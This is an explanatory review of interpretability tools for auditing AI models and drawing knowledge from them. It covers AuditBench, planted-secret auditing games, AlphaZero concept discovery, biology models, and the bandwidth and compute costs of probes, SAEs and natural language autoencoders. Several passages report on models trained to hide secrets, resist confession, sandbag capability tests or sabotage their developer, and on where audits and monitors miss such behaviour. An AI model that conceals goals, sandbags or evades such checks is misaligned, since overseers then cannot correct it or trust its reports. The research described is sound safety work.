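A tool can produce good evidence when researchers test it by itself and still not improve an agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent doesn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text outside the chat format, it never did.

A tool can also distract the agent from something that would have worked. One tool steered the target towards honesty, but the steered model's answers often included false confessions. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Another tool gave the agent summaries of test conversations that a separate program, Petri, had already held with the target. Agents that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions. They found that the target agreed with users who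 were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found its hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that wrote code to pass the tests, the SAE returned features for the input and output formats of programming contests. An investigator might take this as a hint to examine how the model handles test cases, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread evidence from prompting. Petri's summaries correctly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

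A low score on AuditBench may therefore reflect the agent's limits as well as the tool's. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a human expert or a stronger agent might do more with the same SAE features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way a tool presents its evidence may matter less as agents improve. AuditBench didn't include NLAs, so the evidence that NLAs help with audits comes from their developers' audits of a single target model.

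### How the test design affects the results

Narrow training can make a planted secret unusually easy to find, as Nanda cautioned about the J-lens results. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models only on data related to the secrets, and inspection was unrealistically effective on Taboo. For the version described above, they added ten times as much unrelated chat data. Anthropic notes of the NLA audit that in a real case, the training data responsible for a problem might be extremely rare, or there might be no specific data to find.

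The way researchers plant a secret can favour prompting too. On AuditBench, the best prompting tool had models continue ordinary text. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which are also ordinary text. On models that had learned from conversations, its gains were modest and largely disappeared in models given the stronger training against confessing.

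In another respect, the games are harder on prompting than on inspection, because the target models learn to resist questions but not to hide anything from a probe or an SAE. This makes prompting's strong results more impressive, but they may not last if future models become better at keeping secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one auditing game in which this had already happened to some extent. Investigators without access to the models' internals couldn't identify the models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

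The number of guesses also affects the score. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right and the guesses are independent, at least one of ten will be right about 40% of the time. An agent can therefore do well on AuditBench with a list that is mostly wrong, whereas a real auditor would have to decide which of the ten suspicions to act on.

AuditBench also has no innocent models, so it can't be used to measure how often a tool would lead an investigator to flag one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an automated agent correctly identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't flag either innocent model. But the sabotaging models weren't trained to conceal their behaviour, and two innocent models are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. An auditor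 who wrongly flagged half of all innocent models would still have a 25% chance of clearing both.

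## Learning from a model what people did not know

In an auditing game, the researchers know the secret because they planted it. With a network that plays chess better than any person, nobody knows beforehand what there is to find, and the network can't answer questions in words. Sharkey and colleagues argue that when an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed for a scientific task, it probably represents something people don't know.

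A model that outperforms people does not always know something they don't. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. People can learn little from a program that wins only by examining more moves.

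Chess is a good place to look for the other two. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that few fields combine mature human expertise, superhuman machines and decisions whose quality outsiders can check.

### Known concepts in a self-taught network

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search uses the network to explore possible continuations.

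McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, began with concepts people already know. They took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote code for 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they fitted linear probes to up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many stages of training. They compared the results with those from probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels.

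Many concepts were hard to predict until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly over roughly the first ten of the 20 layers in AlphaZero's network. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result from the number of pieces on each side, and the weight for each type of piece approached the value that human players give it.

The probes' largest errors included 12 positions in which a probe for Stockfish's overall score was much too favourable to White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen during an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead, while Stockfish relies on its search for this.

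Probes for known concepts couldn't show what the later layers add. The probes' accuracy mostly levelled off or fell in those layers, so the layers may be choosing moves or computing something the probes didn't test for. The researchers also split the activations into factors without using labels, but they couldn't explain most of the factors in the later layers.

A network's strong preference may be an accident of training rather than a discovery. In one common chess opening, experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. In four training runs, AlphaZero gave one of them, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. Someone who inspected only one run could easily mistake its preference for a discovery.

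### Searching for concepts that human games lack

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts without naming them first. They wanted ideas that explain a plan, so they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker lines it had considered:

1. Find positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points (the standard chess rating), a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61%.
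2. Record the activations for each position in the preferred line and in a weaker one.
3. Find a vector v along which the preferred line has the higher reading at every step. Among all such vectors, choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero.
4. Discard concepts that fail a test of teachability.
5. Discard concepts that human games express just as well.

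For example, suppose the preferred line produces the activations (2, 0, 1, −1) and (3, 1, 0, 0), and the weaker line produces (0, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 0). A vector of zeros would give both lines equal readings, so we require the preferred line's reading to be at least 1 higher each time. The smallest vector that does this is (0.5, 0, 0, 0), which gives readings of 1 and 1.5 for the preferred line and 0 and 0.5 for the weaker one. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reverse the comparison.

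The researchers searched two late layers of AlphaZero where activations from its own games spanned more independent directions than activations from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). The raw positions didn't differ in this way. The extra directions are only a hint of knowledge that people lack, because they may not correspond to useful ideas.

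### The teachability test

A chess player can't interpret a vector, and a new concept has no name. Schut and colleagues add that any description in words will resemble existing ideas. A lens can't put the vector into words, because AlphaZero has no vocabulary. The remaining option is to show examples, which the researchers call prototypes. These are positions in which AlphaZero's plan satisfies the same comparisons along v.

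Any small set of examples has several things in common, and a learner may pick up the wrong one or just memorise the answers. Better performance on new examples is therefore the evidence that a learner has acquired the concept.

The researchers first tried teaching the concept to another network. As the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

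The control students improved much less, so the gain didn't come only from copying a stronger player. After 50 passes through the prototypes, students reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But they also did better than the control students on random positions, so the prototypes may have been better teaching material in general, as well as conveying a particular concept.

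This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, the researchers then rebuilt each remaining vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. For example, suppose human games vary along the first two units and AlphaZero's along the first and third. AlphaZero's directions can rebuild the vector (1, 0, 1, 0) exactly, but human directions leave a squared error of 1, so the vector passes.

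The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter and 175 would pass both. "Novel" here means only that an idea rarely appears in grandmasters' games, so a player might already know it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player got three or four concepts that no other player saw, and went through three phases:

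1. Solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. Study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. Solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

AlphaZero's move counted as the right answer. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
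| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the results for single concepts are weak evidence. On one concept, a grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. Someone who learned nothing and had a 25% chance of solving each puzzle would still solve at least two of four about 26% of the time.

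Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to a gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum, but it is much less certain than reported.

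The larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no human control group. The network students had a control, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions between the two tests. The players may have improved because they got used to the puzzles or learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. They also mention overthinking and differences in difficulty, and call the study a proof of concept.

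A better test would teach one group a concept's prototypes and show another group random AlphaZero positions, then give both groups new puzzles on that concept and on a concept neither group had studied. If the first group did better than the second only on the concept it had studied, general practice would be an unlikely explanation.

### Whether better moves amount to understanding

One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn and exposing the king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and went on developing its pieces. White is better in the resulting position, but the same plan would lose if the pawn were still on its old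 square.

A second puzzle for this concept involved a quiet queen move and, later, a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear what the two plans have in common. They compared the vector with named concepts and found connections to "space" and "recapture", but these don't define the concept.

A player could therefore get better at using a concept that nobody can state. People learn some skills this way, and solving new puzzles shows more than memory. But a player who had learned only that AlphaZero often sacrifices its queen would also solve some of them. A stricter test would be to put the pawn in the first puzzle back on its old square and ask whether the sacrifice still works. Someone who understands the idea should say no and be able to explain why.

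The grandmasters did give reasons. One explained that the quiet queen move stops a knight, protects a pawn and prepares a later advance. But this grandmaster could refer to AlphaZero's line, and explaining a given solution is easier than finding one. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, which would make it possible to test such explanations.

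The concepts the players learned may also apply only to familiar kinds of positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess. It describes another network that plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. A concept taken from such a network might also fail outside standard chess.

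Even a complete success would mean only that the grandmasters understood something about chess. They became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves but learned nothing about how the network computes them, so they wouldn't pass Sharkey and colleagues' test.

People can also learn from a program's moves without any inspection. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study reporting that human Go players improved after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, introduced unconventional strategies. The chess grandmasters also saw only positions and moves, but those positions were chosen by inspecting the network. Choosing positions this way helped the student networks, but nobody has tested whether it helps people.

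### A possible marker for Alzheimer's disease

When a scientific discovery made by a model already has a name, researchers can test it by measurement instead of teaching it by example. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described such a case. The model, Pleiades, comes from Prima Mente, a Goodfire customer, and was trained on human DNA and on methylation, a chemical marking that affects which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood.

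Probes on the model's last layer accurately recovered each fragment's length and methylation, but were less accurate about where in the genome the fragment came from. Goodfire then trained an SAE and used attribution to estimate which features the classifier depended on. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

Goodfire inferred from this that fragment length could itself be a marker for the disease. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically explored them for Alzheimer's. If so, the new knowledge is a connection between two concepts people already had, fragment length and Alzheimer's.

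To test the idea, Goodfire built a simple classifier that doesn't use Pleiades. Goodfire considered seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were most consistently useful. It fitted the classifier to data from 81 people and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort.

| What the simple classifier used | Ranking score on the separate cohort (0.5 is random) | 95% confidence interval |
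|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is reasonable evidence that fragment length carried some information about the diagnosis in new patients. The intervals overlap too much to show that fragment length works better than methylation. On data from people with Parkinson's disease, the final classifier scored 0.51, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

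Goodfire ran the test itself on new patients, and no outside group has yet confirmed the result. No experiment has shown why fragment length would change in Alzheimer's, and Goodfire acknowledges that the pattern could reflect the disease or how the samples were collected. It presents inspection as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, which fairly describes what happened here. Someone familiar with the cancer research might have tried fragment lengths without inspecting the model.

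### When outsiders test a feature

The developers of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA sequences, found an SAE feature associated with prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. They inferred that the model had learned to recognise them without labels. Other researchers have since checked this work.

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested Evo 2's prophage feature on its own set of genomes. In some genomes the feature was active only in the prophage regions, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier based on Evo 2. The feature detects prophages, but less reliably than clean examples suggest. Because biologists already knew about prophages, this result confirms that Evo 2 learned some existing biology but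 doesn't show that it discovered anything new.

Features without a known meaning are the obvious place to look for new biology. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) catalogues more than 107,000 features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of the features matched entries in biological databases. The rest could be undiscovered biology, patterns in how laboratories collected the data, or noise, and the catalogue alone isn't enough to distinguish these. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a toolkit that includes SAEs for DNA models, likewise describes the SAEs as an initial step, not a fully validated tool for discovery.

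The models may also lack the knowledge that biologists most want. Kendiukhov found very little evidence that they represent which genes control which others, and not just which genes tend to be active together. Adding data from several tissues helped only slightly, with success for 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit is in what the models represent. If so, a better inspection method wouldn't recover the missing knowledge.

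## Working out how much each interface conveys and what it costs

Even when a model does represent something useful, a person still has to get it out and take it in, which costs computing power and time. One way to compare interfaces is by their bandwidth, or how much information about the network they deliver. The word can refer to three different quantities:

- Format capacity is the largest number of bits that one reading could contain, given its format.
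- Information preserved is the number of bits that a reading actually reveals about the activation.
- Absorption is how much a person takes in per hour of work.

A printout of an activation has a huge capacity and preserves everything, but a person absorbs almost nothing from it.

### The most that one reading can contain

A language model with 5,376 units in its residual stream and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens has about the dimensions of Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the family that *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes. At 16 bits per number, storing one residual-stream activation takes 5,376 × 16 = 86,016 bits.

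A reading that picks one of N possible answers can contain at most log₂ N bits. This gives a ceiling for each interface:

- A yes-or-no probe has two possible answers, so it returns at most 1 bit.
- A lens that picks one token out of 262,144 returns at most 18 bits, because 2¹⁸ = 262,144. Ten ranked tokens contain at most about 180 bits.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 65,536 entries might have 50 of them active. There are about 2⁵⁸⁶ ways to choose 50 entries out of 65,536, so their identities contain at most about 586 bits. Giving the strength of each one to 8 bits would add another 400.
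- A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes about 500 tokens, which contain at most 500 × 18 = 9,000 bits.

The last figure covers every possible string of tokens, including gibberish. Readable English is much more predictable. If each token carried 3 bits on average, the whole description would contain 1,500 bits.

An upper limit on how much an interface can convey can rule out some explanations of how it works. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues argue that an NLA's verbaliser can't copy out the whole source text, because they trained it on activations from texts longer than 500 tokens and its descriptions are shorter than that. It does sometimes quote parts of the text.

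A 500-token chatbot reply has the same ceiling as a 500-token NLA description, whether or not either is true, so the ceiling doesn't measure knowledge. The 86,016 bits of storage also include any noise in the numbers. If rounding each number to 8 bits left the model's output unchanged, half of those bits would have held nothing the model used.

The most important reading can be one that conveys few bits. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, even a perfect attack probe conveys only about 0.011 bits per request on average, because the answer is nearly always "no". An investigator would still want that answer more than a long description of the request's grammar.

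### How much a reading preserves

One way to measure how much information a reading preserves is to test whether it identifies the activation it describes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment by Chalnev with a system much like an NLA. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Choosing correctly among 1,000 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Allowing for the errors, the descriptions must have contained at least 9.3 bits of information identifying the activation.

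The descriptions may have preserved much more information, but a test with 1,000 candidates can't measure more than 10 bits or show whether they were the bits an investigator needed. Linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did, so some properties were easier to recover from the activations than from the descriptions.

A description can have a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) and still omit important information. Suppose one unit accounts for 70% of the variance in a model's activations and represents only how common the current word is, while the other units represent what the user wants. A description that captures the first unit perfectly and omits the rest has an FVE of 0.7.

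### How much a person can absorb

Reading speed limits how much a person can take in from written output. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* puts the normal range at about 200 to 400 and finds little evidence that people can read much faster and still understand well.

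Listening probably wouldn't be faster than reading. *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that people's reading rate is very similar to the rate at which they listen most efficiently, which suggests that reading speed is limited by understanding language rather than by moving the eyes.

Three words take up about four tokens, so a 500-token NLA description has about 375 words and takes 95 seconds to read. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would produce 5 million tokens, or 3.75 million words, which would take about 260 hours to read. Someone who read at 400 words per minute would still need 156 hours.

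A person reading 238 words per minute, at 3 bits per token, takes in roughly 16 bits per second, or 57,000 per hour. Even if someone could translate all 86,016 bits of an activation into readable English, reading the translation would take an hour and a half.

Inventories are slow to read because they have so many entries, even though each entry is short. At one minute per entry, the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take 5,120 hours, or about two and a half working years of 2,000 hours each. Anthropic's 34 million SAE features would take about 283 working years. A minute is optimistic because it leaves little time to test a label on new text.

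With a probe, most of the human work comes first. Labelling 500 examples at 30 seconds each takes just over four hours. After that, the probe can screen any number of requests, and people need to read only the ones it flags.

### What the computing costs

The computation an interface requires also has two parts, setting it up and using it. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning stage of NLA training took 1.5 days on 16 H100 graphics processors, or 576 GPU-hours (1.5 × 24 × 16), and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The supervised training before that stage took additional GPU time.

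Training in Bazzani and Mossing's set-up takes time largely because the verbaliser has to generate so many descriptions. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, they used 500 training steps with a batch size of 256 and eight descriptions per activation. That comes to about a million descriptions if the batch size counts activations, or 128,000 if it counts descriptions. At 500 tokens each, the total would be between 64 million and 512 million tokens.

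Other methods need far less computing. Beaglehole and his colleagues extracted a concept vector in under a minute on one graphics processor, and Nanda's team built a J-lens for a much larger model in about eight GPU-hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles to answer questions. The oracles that had first learned to reproduce the text before an activation took less computing than those that started from an NLA, and were often about as good.

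The compute needed to train an SAE depends mainly on the size of its dictionary and the amount of text. Suppose we train an SAE with 65,536 entries on one layer of Gemma-3-27B, using a billion tokens and a GPU that sustains 400 trillion arithmetic operations per second. Running the model to collect the activations takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁹ operations and training the SAE takes about 0.4 × 10¹⁹, for a total of about 40 GPU-hours. With 34 million entries, the total rises to about 1,600 GPU-hours, nearly three times the figure for the NLA, so an SAE doesn't necessarily take less compute. These estimates exclude the work of labelling the SAE's features.

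The interfaces differ much more in how much computation they take to run. A linear probe multiplies 5,376 pairs of numbers and adds up the results, which takes about 11,000 operations. The smaller SAE's encoder needs about 700 million. A model with 27 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so processing one token takes about 54 billion operations and writing a 500-token description takes about 27 trillion. The probe adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run the model, and the SAE adds about 1%. Describing every token with an NLA takes about 500 times as much computation as running the model.

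Developers can leave probes running all the time. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic uses them as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to apply an NLA to every token during full-scale reinforcement learning. They also find it impractical to cover every token of a single transcript beyond about 10,000 tokens.

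Auditors can spread the training compute over several versions of a model if one NLA works on all of them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the FVE falls only a little when an NLA interprets lightly fine-tuned copies of its original model. Sharing one NLA among twelve copies would reduce the training compute from 576 GPU-hours to 48 per copy.

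A small drop in FVE could still be a serious loss, because the part the NLA fails to describe might be what the fine-tuning added. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. NLAs for the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. This is encouraging, although a secret word is easy to detect.

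### Reading only a sample

The simplest way to reduce the reading is to read the descriptions at only a random sample of positions. If an NLA's descriptions mention the secret word at 14% of positions, 20 random descriptions will all miss it only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰), and reading them takes about half an hour. The investigator must also recognise the word as the secret, since the descriptions mention many other words.

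Sampling works much less well when the evidence is concentrated in one place. In the earlier example, the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared in 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, and a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed all of them. An investigator would need descriptions of about 560 random tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20, and reading them would take nearly 15 hours.

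A probe that takes little compute could scan every token and pick out the positions worth describing, but the result would then depend on the probe. For example, someone who chose positions with a deception probe would probably miss a problem unrelated to deception.

Sampling can also check an inventory. Suppose someone tests 500 randomly chosen feature labels and finds no errors. If a share p of all the labels were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so at 95% confidence the result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.6%. In an inventory of 34 million features, that could mean up to about 200,000 wrong labels.

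For many purposes, an error rate of at most 0.6% would be excellent. But someone looking for a rare and dangerous feature needs to know about that particular feature, and a random sample of 500 almost certainly won't include it. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require checking about 3 million labels without finding an error, which would take 25 working years at a minute per label.

### Letting models write the labels

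Automated labelling saves most of this human time but costs money. Choi and colleagues paid $0.046 per neuron. At that rate, labelling 65,536 features would cost about $3,000, and labelling 34 million would cost about $1.6 million. An AI company could afford that, but the quality of the labels would be limited by the models that wrote and tested them.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, show what newer tools can do. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

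- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these values back after removing the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write text that excited the neuron more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

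The second and third tests are stricter than checking whether a label sounds right. The second also measures whether a description captures what matters for the network's output, which a correlation with the neuron's values doesn't measure directly.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because telling strong examples from random text is fairly easy. False alarms could also outnumber real cases, as with probes for rare attacks. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time about both active and inactive passages, only about one in 54 of the passages it labels active would actually be active.

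A faulty tool can also make the same mistake on every neuron, which is worse than making random mistakes because repeated runs won't average it out. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated jobs. It was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, but the labelling tool had used only the text before each token. If the tool that checks the labels also uses only the preceding text, it may confirm the wrong labels.

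### Letting agents do the reading

A language model can also read the output and report what matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that agents can search, group and summarise NLA descriptions across many activations. In their study of whether models suspect they are being tested, a judge model read 50 descriptions per transcript, which would have taken a person about 79 minutes.

A single flagged description was enough to count a transcript as aware, so the judge could agree with the researchers' own grading 97% of the time and still wrongly flag many transcripts. If it wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, with 50 descriptions per transcript, it would flag 78% of transcripts that showed no awareness (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). But it flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, which implies a rate of about 0.08% per description on such text. That result is much more reassuring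 than the 97% agreement.

Delegation adds more steps where information can be lost. Suppose the verbaliser, the judge and an agent that summarises the judge's findings each pass on 90% of the important points. If their losses are independent, about 73% of those points reach the person, but they may not be independent, because models with similar training may overlook the same things. In the AuditBench tests, an agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion despite having the right evidence.

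People still have to check the last model in the chain, but they can do so efficiently. For example, they can mix in activations with known answers, without telling the agent which ones they are, and count how many it gets right. This measures the whole chain at once. As in the auditing games, though, the planted cases may be easier than the real ones.

### Whether the work gets easier as the map grows

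All these estimates assume that the thousandth neuron takes as much work as the first. Cammarata disputes this by comparing the work to a crossword. Suppose a neuron has eight plausible descriptions, and each neighbouring neuron that researchers already understand rules out half of those remaining. Three such neighbours leave only one description. If the neuron has ten important neighbours, researchers will understand about one of them when the map is 10% complete and about nine when it is 90% complete.

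He also argues, in a passage thezvi quotes, that larger models are easier to label because their neurons are narrower. One of his examples is a neuron for feeling vindicated when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. But even if each neuron is easier to label, a larger model has more of them. If a model has ten times as many neurons and each takes half as long to label, the whole job takes five times as long. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

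Some evidence suggests that a complete map of a small network is possible. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After he retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping the size and data the same, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. This is his own judgement about one fairly small image network, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

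Tigges and colleagues trace which neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, so they already use some of the context that a fuller map would provide, but none of their three main findings measures whether labelling gets easier as more of the map is completed. A direct test would have agents describe the same neurons with and without their neighbours' labels and compare how well the descriptions predict new activations.

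Wrong labels could also spread. If 5% of labels are wrong, there is a 37% chance that at least one of a neuron's nine labelled neighbours is mislabelled (1 − 0.95⁹). A wrong crossword answer usually causes a conflict that the solver notices, but a vague label can fit almost anything, so it may never cause one.

The more serious objection, raised by Nanda, is that a map of single neurons can leave out rare combinations even if every label is right. The Hindustan Times illustrates this with neurons for pointed objects and socks. If a combination occurs once in a billion tokens, a collection of 10 billion tokens contains only about ten cases. Researchers who describe each neuron from its strongest examples would have no particular reason to notice them.

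A related worry is that ignoring weak activations could badly affect a few predictions while barely changing the average. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, which makes the map much simpler. The model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss was 2 to begin with, that is an increase of 0.058. This would hardly matter if it were spread evenly across tokens, but if all of it fell on 1% of them, the loss on those would rise by 5.8, and the model would typically give the right token about 1/330 of its earlier probability.

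Rare combinations matter less for explaining something a model has already done. An investigator can record which neurons were active and trace only those, without listing every possible combination beforehand. A fuller map would make this quicker because more of the active neurons would already have labels. Ruling out behaviour that nobody has seen is much harder, because the investigator must know which combinations an untested input could produce. The argument that understanding compounds therefore gives fairly good reason to expect easier investigations, but much weaker reason to expect guarantees about unseen behaviour.

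### The interfaces side by side

The table assumes the dimensions of Gemma-3-27B, a single layer and a reading speed of 238 words per minute. It counts each raw number, yes-or-no answer and lens token as one word, and each SAE feature label as eight words. The reading times cover all the output for a 10,000-token transcript, without sampling or help from another model.

| Interface | Most bits from one activation | Time to read the output for 10,000 tokens | Operations per activation | Setting it up |
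|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 86,016 | About 3,800 hours, with almost nothing learned | None beyond running the model | Nothing |
| Yes-or-no probe | 1 | 42 minutes, or less if people read only the alarms | About 11,000 | A few hours of labelling; as little as a minute of computing |
| Lens, ten tokens | 180 | 7 hours | About 3 billion | Nothing for a logit lens; about 8 GPU-hours for one large model's J-lens |
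| SAE, 50 active features out of 65,536 | 586, without their strengths | 280 hours | About 700 million | About 40 GPU-hours for a billion tokens, plus $3,000 for labels |
| NLA, 500-token description | 9,000 | 260 hours | About 27 trillion | 576 GPU-hours, plus supervised training |
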